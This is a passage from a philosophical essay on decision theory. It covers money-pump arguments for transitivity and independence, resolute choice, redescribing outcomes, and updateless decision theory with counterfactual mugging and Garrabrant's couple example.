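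He is right that the agent cannot keep its original preferences and act on them at every node without paying. To keep A, Mr. S. must come to prefer A to C, which breaks the cycle. In the other tree, the agent must come to prefer the coin toss to the $1M, and this removes its violation of independence.

As Thoma points out, the agent can change its preferences for a single problem, return to the old ones afterwards, and make a different change next time, so it does not follow that it should have had different preferences from the start. Preferential Invulnerability rules out preferences in every situation only if they force the agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some situation, and an agent that can revise its preferences is not forced to do so. Gustafsson stipulates that the preferences stay fixed throughout his trees, so the argument shows that it is irrational to keep such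 preferences all the way through a pump, not that it is irrational to have them at all.

This defence becomes less useful the further ahead an agent plans. Thoma notes that if an agent treats its whole life as one decision problem, a temporary change lasts as long as a permanent one. Thoma also argues that resolute agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory and consider everything relevant behave much like expected utility maximisers. A gamble that looks too risky alone adds little to the overall risk when it is one of a great many.

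Gustafsson has another objection, which does not rely on Separability either. Refusing the first offer is different from refusing it while also revising one's preferences, so a tree in which Mr. S. could do either should have a separate branch for each. The original tree has no branch for revision. If we add one, we can also attach a cost to it high enough to deter him, and he is then back in the original pump. Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection on the grounds that an extra branch would be appropriate if adopting a plan and following it were a single decision, but a resolute agent can still depart from the plan at each later node. This is a good answer for an agent that has to renew its resolve as it goes, but it is less convincing if one act at the start is enough to fix what the agent will prefer from then on.

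### Other ways of keeping to a plan

One possible account is that an agent can no longer depart from a plan once it has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who have made a plan still seem able to break it, even if they never do. This account also changes the problem, because in the original tree Mr. S. is free to accept the later offers. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options. Rabinowicz's reply doesn't help here, because an agent that cannot deviate does settle everything with one decision, which is a form of binding. A defender could say instead that Mr. S. is able to take C but certainly won't. That would be enough to change the prediction at node 1, but the defender would still need one of the other accounts to explain why he won't.

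Rabinowicz proposes, more modestly, that the agent keeps to its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. This never requires the agent to act against a preference, so it does not help in the Upfront Money Pump or the $1M/$3M tree, where the agent does prefer to depart. It does help in the pump against incomplete preferences, in which a woman who cannot rank an apple against an orange pays a cent to keep her apple because she might otherwise end up with something worse. If she plans to keep the apple and sticks to that plan whenever she has no preference for anything else, she can refuse every offer and pay nothing. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the strong form of independence both rely on completeness, so they would lose support too.

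Gustafsson replies that if the agent does not prefer following the plan to departing from it, departing is not irrational. This again presupposes that her having made the plan is irrelevant, as Separability implies. But she only needs to be able to reliably expect that she will not depart, whether or not departing would be irrational, and Gustafsson says that Rabinowicz stresses this expectation. Gustafsson's case for completeness requires his rule of caution to apply even to someone who knows that she will keep to her plan, and this is the least persuasive part of the case.

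The agent might also have a second-order preference for being steadfast, which leads it to follow its plans while its ordinary preferences stay the same. Gustafsson objects that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which should already include any weight it gives to honouring its commitments. This objection is about what counts as a preference and does not rely on Separability. A defender could reply that steadfastness is a rule for using one's preferences rather than a further preference, but would then again have to explain why an agent should follow the rule against its overall preference. If the defender instead accepts Gustafsson's point, keeping the plan becomes part of the outcome, and Mr. S. no longer faces a simple choice between A and C.

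A general desire for stability may even support expected utility theory. Thoma argues that people who want their choice dispositions to remain stable over time and across situations have a reason to satisfy transitivity and independence. They could avoid exploitation by adjusting their preferences for each new problem, but they would lose some of that stability.

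## Whether outcomes can include plans and missed chances

If keeping a plan is part of an outcome, then "A, as planned" is a different outcome from "A". Mr. S. could prefer C to "A" and still prefer "A, as planned" to C. Many apparent violations of the axioms disappear when we describe outcomes in this much detail.

Take the Allais preferences, for a sure $1M over a gamble with a 1% risk of nothing, and for a 10% chance of $5M over an 11% chance of $1M. *On The Independence Axiom* explains them partly by how bad it is to get nothing when one could have had a certain million, and treats this as a reason to give up independence. But the same explanation can also save independence, if "$0 after giving up a sure million" is a different outcome from "$0". Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1M a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of v, and let $0 after giving up a sure million have a utility of −r. An expected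 utility maximiser then prefers the sure $1M if

1 > 0.10v + 0.89 − 0.01r, that is, r > 10v − 11,

and prefers the 10% chance of $5M if 0.10v > 0.11, that is, v > 1.1. With v = 1.2, any r above 1 produces the Allais preferences. That is a lot of regret, since getting nothing in this way would have to be worse than an ordinary $0 by more than $1M is better than it.

The new description also affects the money pump against these preferences, in which the person pays $1,000 before a coin toss to avoid any later offers. One of those offers is to swap the gamble for a sure $1M, for a small fee. If the person declines every offer and the gamble fails, they end up with the worse kind of $0, having given up a sure million. Paying the $1,000 prevents this because the offer is never made, so they are not simply paying for what they could have kept for free.

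### Limits on redescription

Without some limit, this move would leave the axioms empty, as Filipović (2024) shows in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. He begins with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains just to stay at home would be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward differs from staying at home without being one, the cycle becomes an ordinary ranking:

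home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home as a coward.

That seems reasonable, but Filipović's other character, Herb, can redescribe his outcomes in the same way. Herb buys shares only to make money, yet he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of odd feelings about particular pairings. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his cycle disappears too. Anyone with cyclic preferences can do this, so transitivity would rule out no preferences.

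Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tries to avoid this result without restricting what people may care about. As Filipović reports the argument, transitivity still constrains preferences that a person cannot act on, which Dreier calls non-practical. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. If turning down the mountains always makes him a coward, he can never face that choice, but he can imagine it. Filipović objects that Herb can easily supply the non-practical preferences he needs, such as preferring Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and his choices will still be circular.

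Broome's own solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In Gustafsson's adaptation, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for sure and getting the other for sure. He changes the wording because some outcomes may be so different that a rational agent could not rank them. No preference between them would then be rational, so Broome's rule would wrongly treat them as the same.

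The coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three but cannot tell either from two. This seems to be a problem for the test, because if rationality requires indifference whenever two cups taste the same, all three cups are the same outcome. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

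Both tests require a judgement about which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Broome used the problem of redescription to argue against this view, and Gustafsson accepts that his test departs from a purely formal decision theory.

Filipović doubts that anyone can apply such a test without circular reasoning. Suppose Maurice prefers the mountains because he would feel silly turning them down and then watching a documentary about mountains at home. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes it worse. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different. And if feeling silly can make outcomes different, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings cannot. Filipović suggests that we stop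 redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. It might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This conflicts with Gustafsson's conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational in every situation.

### The parent who tosses a coin

Machina argues that a rational person may take account of what can no longer happen, using an example adapted from the economist Peter Diamond. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. If outcomes specify only who gets the treat, her preferences violate the "if and only if" version of independence, which requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to either child for certain.

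Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. If the mother now considered only what was still possible, she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat. Someone could charge her $2 for a second toss, and she would pay whichever way the first had landed. Each child would have the same even chance as before, and she would be $2 poorer. A sensible mother gives Abigail the treat. On Machina's reading, she does so because Benjamin has already had his chance, even though that chance is now gone.

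Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Suppose a fair allocation is worth 1 to the mother and an unfair one 0.8, whichever child gets the treat. Handing it over without a toss is worth 0.8, and tossing a coin and abiding by the result is worth 1. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail is worth 1 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 0.8. A second toss is worth 0.9 if it is unfair to take the treat from Abigail after she has won it. The mother therefore tosses once and abides by the result. She satisfies independence, and after the toss she needs to consider only the outcomes she can still bring about.

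On the other reading, fairness belongs to the lottery, and the outcomes are only the possible allocations. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example in this form and proves that even very weak notions of fairness in the chances people receive conflict with independence. Gustafsson can accept this result and reply that a bare allocation leaves out something the mother cares about. Both readings explain why she stops after one toss. His seems more natural here, because how she treats the children is part of what happens to them. But the axioms apply to sure prospects, and on his reading one of these is a sure prospect of Abigail's winning a fair toss. This makes little sense, because a toss she is certain to win is not fair.

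Redescription works less well for a person with the Allais preferences who would feel no regret and simply dislikes the risk in the gamble as a whole, because nothing about the $0 itself is worse for this person. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if attitudes to uncertain prospects can help define an agent's ends in their own right, the agent's behaviour in decision trees does not show that it is irrational.

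Gustafsson discusses a related argument by Thoma, which involves two standards of success. On the first, an agent should at each moment bring about the prospect it then prefers. On the second, it should be guided throughout by its ranking of the prospects available at the start. The first supports backward induction, and the second supports judging the agent by the plans it could have followed. After a successful draw in the $1M/$3M tree, the first favours the sure $1M and the second favours the coin toss. Gustafsson answers that an agent whose preferences force it to violate one of the standards is irrational, which is what he set out to show, and that the standards never conflict for expected utility maximisers. This answer persuades only someone who already accepts both standards.

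### Caring about a plan for its own sake

Gustafsson considers a version of resolute choice, which he calls the Fine-Grained Approach, that relies on redescribing outcomes. Suppose Mr. S. has refused the first two offers in the Upfront Money Pump, as he planned, and can now have A or C. He may see this as a choice between "A, as planned" and "C, against the plan". If he prefers the first, he can keep A without paying and without acting against any preference.

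Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for Mr. S. to care about this. Whatever reasons he had for adopting the plan no longer apply at node 3, and having once decided on it is not itself a reason to carry it out. Leaving the plan aside, he prefers C to A now, as he did when he made the plan. By Gustafsson's test, "A, as planned" is therefore the same outcome as A.

One could reply that people who value keeping promises care about something similar. *On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice by pointing out that people follow through on commitments that have become burdensome. If Mr. S. had promised a colleague to stay in post A, few would think him irrational for caring about breaking his word, even if the colleague would never find out. "C, having broken a promise" would then be a different outcome from "C". A resolution is not quite the same, because a promise gives the colleague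 a claim on Mr. S. that only the colleague can waive. Mr. S. can release himself from a resolution whenever he likes, and at node 3 he has a motive to do so.

This difference shows that a resolution may give Mr. S. no reason to refuse C, but not that he would be irrational to care about keeping the resolution, which is what Gustafsson's test requires. Someone might value being steadfast without needing a reason, just as people prefer one flavour of ice cream to another.

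Such a preference must be strong to help. In the $1M/$3M tree, the agent will swap unless it dislikes breaking its plan by more than 0.09, the difference in value between the sure $1M and the coin toss. If the offer is $1.4M, which the agent would also plan to refuse, the dislike must exceed 0.29. An agent with a weaker dislike foresees that it would swap, so it pays the exploiter at the start. The exploiter can therefore raise the later offer at no cost. An agent with a strong enough dislike avoids paying, but once we count broken plans among the outcomes, it no longer has the preferences that the pump was meant to exploit.

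Another possibility is that the agent cares about not being pumped. At node 3 of the standard pump, Mr. S. has traded twice and can keep B − $50 or pay again for A − $75. He might refuse to pay because A − $75 is worse for him when he could have kept A for free. Gustafsson calls this a sunk-cost mistake, because Mr. S. has already lost the chance to keep A for free whatever he does next, so that loss should not affect his choice. Robert Nozick questioned whether people should always ignore sunk costs, and Machina tried to defend agents that violate independence against the charge. Gustafsson replies that Machina shows only that what an agent has actually done can affect the value of its options. Having eaten lunch changes what a second lunch is worth, but it is harder to see why a lunch that one could have eaten but didn't should change it.

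The sunk-cost objection is less convincing for the Upfront Money Pump, where Mr. S. has lost nothing when he receives the first offer. He might refuse to pay $25 for A because he could keep it for free, and then take B at the next node. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. knows he will not keep A if he refuses, because nothing can pump him at the later nodes and his ordinary preferences will lead him to take B. He should therefore treat A without the fee as already lost, and prefer A⁻ to B. But at node 1 Mr. S. can still get A by refusing three times. A counts as lost only because he predicts that he would take B, and he makes this prediction by assuming that he will not care about his plan at the later nodes.

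Gustafsson denies that his objection makes it rational to be pumped. It is irrational for someone who prefers more money to pay for what they could keep for free, but not to pay for something they can no longer have for free.

### Outcomes that do not fit the tree

Detailed outcomes can also make a money pump impossible to set up. Suppose Maurice has a cycle that includes the outcome "home when the only alternative is Rome", and he prefers mountaineering to this outcome. No exploiter can let him choose between the two, because mountaineering would then be an alternative. Gustafsson uses his test to avoid this problem. If Maurice cares about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives itself, the outcome should be described as "home without being a coward", which an exploiter could offer alongside mountaineering. This may be hard to arrange, since whatever keeps staying home from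 being cowardly, such as a friend who needs his company, may also change how much he values staying home.

This is an instance of Schwarz's difficulty with trees in which the same outcome has to occur at several points. Drawing on Dreier, he adds that if agents may care about anything at all, the lotteries in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem may be ill-defined too. An agent with no preferences about such lotteries technically violates the axioms, but the violation need not affect any choice that an exploiter could use.

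His proposed repair, which starts from an agent that cares only about money, runs as follows.

1. If this agent's preferences over monetary lotteries satisfy the axioms, it ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some function of money. Schwarz takes this function to measure how much the agent wants each sum.
2. So if the agent does not maximise expected utility, it violates an axiom, and a money pump can make it lose money that it could have kept.
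3. A rule that leads to avoidable losses is a bad rule for an agent that wants only money. The correct general rule of choice must therefore agree with expected utility theory for this agent, and expected utility theory is plausibly the simplest rule that does.

Schwarz compares this with the debate about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put money in boxes according to what it expected the agent to choose. Philosophers usually stipulate that the agent cares only about money. If following a decision rule would be a mistake for this agent, they reject it for all agents.

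The first step is open to doubt. An agent could want each extra dollar equally and still rank gambles by the expected square root of its wealth. It would satisfy the axioms, so no pump would reveal that its choices do not match the strength of its desires. Schwarz acknowledges that the last step is an inference to the simplest rule, not a proof. Within the example, his stipulation does prevent the agent from counting regret, fairness or a broken plan as part of an outcome. But an agent that cares only about money may still care about how its chances of different sums are spread, and if it is resolute, it could keep to its plan without redescribing the outcomes.

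## Updateless choice and the case for independence

A resolute agent can only keep to a plan it has already adopted. If an exploiter surprises it halfway through a decision tree, it has no plan for that situation and will choose as though the tree began there. An updateless agent works out which plan would have been best from the start and follows it, even if it is considering the decision for the first time.

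### Choosing a policy by the prior

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Let P be the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. Each policy has a prospect L(π), in which the probability of an outcome is the total prior probability of the worlds where following π leads to it. An updateless agent then does three things:

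1. It ranks the prospects L(π) of all the available policies.
2. It picks a policy π* with the highest-ranked prospect.
3. When it observes o, it takes the action π*(o).

An agent that updates discards the worlds in which it would not have observed o, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and chooses the action with the best prospect under the new probabilities. The definition of updateless choice doesn't specify how the agent ranks prospects.

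The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output. The agent considers all the worlds that might be running it, which are also represented as programs, and picks the output whose consequences across those worlds it likes best. It never sets a world's probability to zero because of what it has observed.

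McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out this version formally, together with an improvement that Dai suggested in 2010. In the original version, an agent with input X gives each output Y the value

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E)·U(E).

Here E is a list with one possible history for each world, U(E) is the utility of the whole list, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that these histories would occur if the agent returned Y on receiving X. In the improved version, the agent sets its input aside and evaluates each policy f as a whole:

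EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E).

The agent first finds the best policy and then applies it to its input. The change matters when the outputs for different inputs have to fit together. Suppose two copies of the program receive the numbers 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one answers "A" and the other "B". An agent that picks an answer only for its own number has to guess what it would have answered to the other, which it can avoid by choosing the policy "A on 1, B on 2". LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* uses this later form and defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the agent's prior beliefs.

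### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case, slightly older than Dai's proposal, comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In it, a being called Omega never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and now asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails.

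| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on the coin compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless agent compares the two rows and pays. Omega doesn't need to predict perfectly for paying to be better. If it predicts correctly with probability q whichever policy the agent has, paying has an expected value of $5,000q − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

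Nesov rules out the usual explanations for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if it refused, and a resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out. The agent will also never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect.

Even an earlier resolution to pay might not justify paying after tails. An agent that pays then is $100 poorer than it would have been without any resolution, so by Gauthier's test it should refuse. For the same reason, the plan to pay fails McClennen's requirement that a plan be good for the agent at every stage. Keeping the coin toss in the $1M/$3M tree passes Gauthier's test, so an agent needs a stronger commitment to its plans to pay in counterfactual mugging than to avoid the money pumps.

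An updateless agent's choice also depends on its prior, even after it learns which situation it is in. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and the probability of No-mega is p. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. If p is higher, it refuses even after it has met Omega and knows it won't meet No-mega. Another reader thought it obviously wrong to rely on an old probability when one has a better-informed one.

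An agent can pay Omega without violating independence. It would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet it prefers the policy on which it loses $100 on tails. These preferences are consistent with independence, which applies only when two options are mixed with the same third prospect. Here the policies differ on heads, where the agent gets $10,000 if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse. An agent that values each dollar equally and maximises expected utility over policies satisfies independence and will pay.

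The agent does violate Decision-Tree Separability, because its choice to pay depends on a branch it can no longer reach. Even an expected utility maximiser can't find its best plan here by choosing the best continuation after each event, because what it gets after heads depends on what it would do after tails. So anyone who thinks it is right to pay Omega has a reason to doubt Separability that doesn't depend on the Allais preferences or any other violation of independence.

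### Garrabrant's argument

In December 2022, Scott Garrabrant used this doubt against expected utility theory in a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. As far as he knew, every argument for the theory assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else. His argument has the following steps when applied to the money pump for independence.

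1. The exploiter profits only if the agent would change course after an observation. In the $1M/$3M tree, the agent must be willing to swap the coin toss for $1M once the draw has succeeded. Otherwise it has no reason to pay $1,000 beforehand.
2. The agent is willing to swap only because, after the draw, it evaluates its options by the worlds in which the draw succeeded and ignores those in which it failed.
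3. An updateless agent continues to take account of both.
4. The exploiter therefore cannot profit from an updateless agent, and the pump gives such an agent no reason to satisfy independence.

Garrabrant adds that reflectively stable agents, those that would not choose to change how they make decisions, are updateless. This claim depends on arguments about self-modification. If it is true, the exception covers the agents that decision theorists should care about most.

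In the $1M/$3M tree, the updateless agent declines the first offer. When the draw succeeds, it still ranks the policy of keeping the coin toss (0.69) above the policy of swapping (0.57), so it keeps the toss and pays nothing.

Machina's agent makes the same comparison as the updateless agent, but the two may choose differently in the Omega case. If Machina's agent treats what would have happened on heads as fixed, paying only makes its overall prospect worse. The updateless agent treats the result on heads as depending on its policy.

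Because an updateless agent needs no earlier plan, it would also keep the coin toss if it first heard of the $1M after the draw. The same reasoning applies to every choice it faces, since every choice had some prior probability of arising. Suppose the agent had a chance p of getting to choose between $1M and the coin toss, and would otherwise have gained nothing. With the probability weights used for this agent, it takes the $1M only if p was above about 0.96. If p was one in a thousand, the policy of choosing the toss has about 1.6 times the value of the policy of choosing the $1M, and the agent would turn down even a sure $2.1M for an even chance of $3M. So an updateless agent that violates independence because it likes certainty will hardly ever act on that liking, and may take gambles that most people would think reckless.

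### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant has a more sympathetic example, in which the agent is a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice finds it about as good as Boston. They will go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they think it fair to go to Atlanta, because Bob had such a good chance of getting what he wanted.

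A rule close to the one Garrabrant proposes produces these preferences. Suppose the places have these values for the two of them:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The couple work out the expected value of a prospect for each person and multiply the two results. Boston scores 2 × 5 = 10 and Atlanta 4 × 2 = 8, so they prefer Boston. With the chance of California included, the policies compare as follows:

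| Policy | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | 20.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |

The couple violate independence because they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer Atlanta to Boston when each is mixed with the same 80% chance of California.

An exploiter could wait until Bob fails to get the job and then offer to let the couple move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. They would have accepted if California had never been possible, but they refuse because they still count the worlds in which Bob is happy in California. Garrabrant also considers a version in which they have no plan. Bob gets the offer and they decide to go, but the employer's money and the offer disappear overnight. They have never compared Atlanta with Boston, but they may still choose Atlanta because they would have chosen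 that policy if they had thought about it in time.

One of Garrabrant's readers objected that Bob could agree to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might leave both of them better off than a policy of moving to Atlanta. Garrabrant answered that he had picked a large decision so that no adequate compensation would be available. Another thought that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for settling disagreements, in which case the axioms never applied to it. Garrabrant believes a single person can treat their own conflicting concerns in the same way, but one person's concerns do not have claims against each other as spouses do. A third suggested including the job offer in the description of the outcome, which would save independence in the same way as Gustafsson's treatment of the mother who tosses a coin.

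### Updateless agents that satisfy independence

Garrabrant's couple are updateless and violate independence, but most formulations of updateless decision theory have the agent maximise expected utility over policies. Garrabrant accepts this. He claims only that nothing in updateless choice requires it, since an agent could start from any complete and transitive ranking of prospects and choose the policy whose prospect comes first. Whether an agent updates and whether it satisfies independence are separate questions, as its behaviour in the two examples shows:

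| Agent | Pays $1,000 in the $1M/$3M tree? | Pays Omega $100 after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, updates | no | no |
| Expected utility, updateless | no | yes |
| Violates independence, updates with foresight | yes | no |
| Violates independence, updateless | no | yes |

Dai's original proposal leaves room for violations of independence. It assigns utility to a whole list of histories, one for each world. If the agent's preferences about each world do not depend on what happens in the others, Dai represents them by a probability for each world and a utility function for its histories. Otherwise the utility of the list can be any function, including the couple's product. *Towards a New Decision Theory* does take an expectation, but over mathematical uncertainty about what the world-programs will compute. Dai calls even this a "temporary placeholder" until someone finds the right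 way to handle such uncertainty.

*On The Independence Axiom*, published in March 2026, draws a stronger conclusion than Garrabrant. It treats updating as formally identical to evaluating branches separately, as independence requires, and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be precisely those that violate the axiom. This doesn't follow, because the updateless expected utility maximiser in the table never updates, yet its ranking of policies satisfies independence. One of the essay's critics made the same objection, comparing the apparent violation to the way an agent can seem to reject the better option in Newcomb's problem.

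The essay's main alternative to expected utility comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Its agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, and expected wealth when they add up. The essay argues that the agent's utility function therefore depends on its circumstances, and that this violates independence. Another critic replied that the agent's aim stays fixed and only the best way of pursuing it changes. If that aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

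The essay also uses growth rates to defend the Ellsberg preferences, and here it makes a mathematical mistake. For someone who repeatedly bets a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, with a chance p of winning each time, the growth rate is

g(p) = p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f).

For a fixed f, this function is linear in p, so uncertainty about p does not change the average growth rate. The essay mistakenly states that the function is concave in p and that not knowing p therefore lowers the average. Its second reason, that someone who knows p can choose a better f, is sounder. But an expected utility maximiser would also value knowing p, so this is no reason to give up independence.

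### Caring about worlds one can no longer affect

It may seem odd for an agent to let its choice depend on worlds that it knows are not actual. Dai gave the intuitive case for independence in similar terms in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), two months before proposing the new theory. The intuition is that what happens in one possible world should not affect what the agent prefers in another, because only one of them is actual.

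Dai thought this reasoning breaks down when people are uncertain about where they are rather than about what the world is like. Suppose someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms. Each has a button for vaccine A, a button for vaccine B, and a button that gives A to the original and B to the copy. The person wants at least one of the two to get a vaccine that works, so they press the third button. How good it is for one of them to get vaccine A depends on what the other gets. Dai calls this a preferential interaction between locations and distinguishes it from a physical interaction, in which an action at one location changes what happens at the other.

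Replying to Dai, Nesov extended the point to every kind of uncertainty, because he thinks possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose two equally likely worlds contain different agents, each of which can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Each can expect one and a half units if they both serve each other, but only half a unit if they both serve themselves. The agents can never meet, so the trade depends on each being able to predict the other. A critic answered that once the coin has landed tails, the game is over, and giving up $100 gains nothing in any other branch.

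Dai's distinction helps show how far counterfactual mugging supports Garrabrant. Omega's prediction connects the two branches much as a physical interaction would, because what the agent would do after tails determines what it gets after heads. The branches of the $1M/$3M tree have no such connection, since the agent gets nothing if the draw fails, whatever it would have done at node 2. The agent keeps the coin toss only because the possibility of failure affects how it values the prizes, which is a preferential interaction between worlds, only one of which is actual.

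Someone can therefore pay Omega and still hold that choices in the tree should satisfy independence. An updateless expected utility maximiser does both, since the failed draw adds the same amount to the value of every policy and so never affects its choice. Garrabrant's point was that the argument for independence relies on a step that people have good reason to reject elsewhere. He told one doubter that he was not offering cases like Omega's as directly relevant to an ordinary coin flip. Such cases weaken the argument for independence without providing a reason to violate it.

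### Independence as a principle for policies

Some arguments for independence don't use a money pump. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein (2012) defends the axiom for an agent that makes a single choice between whole policies. She observes that a perfect reasoner could work out what to do in every conceivable situation and record it in a lookup table. Its only decision would then be which table to adopt, and nobody could exploit it with later offers.

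Her example is a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the organiser has had to leave, in which case the game is off and the bet makes no difference. If the game goes ahead, heads is the better bet, and if it doesn't, the two are equally good. So one should bet on heads, without needing to think about what a cancelled game would be like.

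Fallenstein compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make an agent think a hypothesis more probable, and the other would leave its probability unchanged, the agent should already think the hypothesis more probable than it does. Likewise, if one result would make an action more attractive to the agent, and the other would not make it less attractive, the agent should already find the action more attractive than it does.

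The rule about evidence is a theorem because a probability equals the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each is. The comparison assumes that the value of a policy is also an average of this kind. That is true if the agent maximises expected utility, but this is what the argument was supposed to establish. An agent with the $1M/$3M preferences will deny that what it would prefer after a successful draw settles what it should prefer before it. The betting example still has some force by itself, since it is hard to say why a cancelled game should matter to the choice between heads and tails, or why a failed draw should matter to the choice between $1M and the coin toss. Because this argument involves no exploiter, an agent cannot answer it by showing that it would never lose money.

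*On The Independence Axiom* grants that independence is almost trivially true for Fallenstein's perfect reasoner, but objects that real agents live in time and cannot survey all possible histories from outside. This objection fits poorly with the essay's appeal to updateless agents because, as one critic of the essay remarked, every updateless theory steps outside time. Updateless agents choose between whole policies, just as Fallenstein's reasoner does.

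Fallenstein also discusses a parent like Machina's mother, with a car to give away instead of a treat. If the parent would rather flip a coin than ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, even when either answer seems equally likely, then the parent wants something other than a probability of one half for each child. The same question arises for Alice and Bob. Suppose the employer had turned Bob down a week before they made their plans, and they didn't know. Their probability of California was still 80%, so under the product rule they still go to Atlanta. But Bob never had a real chance of the job, so it is less clear that fairness requires him to give up Boston.

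Nesov raises a more basic difficulty, which affects both sides. In his reply to Dai, he had already said that an agent should consider whole strategies, so that there is "only one global decision". He later concluded that this leaves expected utility theory without a foundation for updateless agents. The axioms require an agent's choices in different situations to cohere, but an agent that chooses one policy makes only one choice. We could apply the requirement only by considering what the agent would have chosen if someone had ruled out most of its policies just before it decided, which doesn't happen.

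Fallenstein's article contains a possible answer. People cannot survey all policies themselves, so she imagines them giving the task to an ideal reasoner, along with a formula for choosing the best policy from those that turn out to be feasible. Its writer does not know which policies those will be, so the formula has to cover many possible choices, and one can ask whether its answers are consistent with each other. This answer works for someone who designs an agent or adopts general principles, but not obviously for an agent that already knows all its options.

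Nesov thinks that any theory of decision should include some form of coherence, although he does not know which. He considers its absence a flaw in pure updatelessness, just as unwarranted updating is a flaw in expected utility theory. In his view, neither theory is complete enough to refute the other. Until someone says what coherence requires of a single choice between policies, it remains open whether an updateless agent must even avoid cycles in its ranking of policies.

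## What consistency is still required of an agent that chooses a whole policy

An agent that makes a single choice between whole policies can always find a best one if the set of policies is finite and its ranking of them is complete and transitive. It can go through the list, comparing each policy with the one it has kept so far and keeping whichever it ranks higher. By transitivity, the policy it ends up with is at least as good as every policy it discarded. The ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence. The agent with the $1M/$3M preferences gives each prospect a number, and a finite list of numbers has a highest one whether or not they are expected utilities.

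Even an agent that satisfies all the axioms may have no best option when it chooses from an infinite set. Gustafsson notes that if every option is worse than some other, the agent has to forgo a sure benefit whatever it chooses, though it can still avoid exploitation.

The same problem arises with a cycle in a very small set. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. can choose a plan that leads to A, A⁻ (A minus $25), B or C.

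| Result | He prefers it to | He prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A⁻, B | C |
| A⁻ | B | A, C |
| B | C | A, A⁻ |
| C | A, A⁻ | B |

Every option in the table is beaten by another, so a rule that permits only unbeaten options permits nothing here. The uncovered-choice rule, which keeps a resolute Mr. S. from planning to pay, is less strict. It excludes an option only if another available option covers it. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything Y beats. A covers A⁻, so the rule excludes A⁻. C beats A but does not cover it, because A beats B and C does not.

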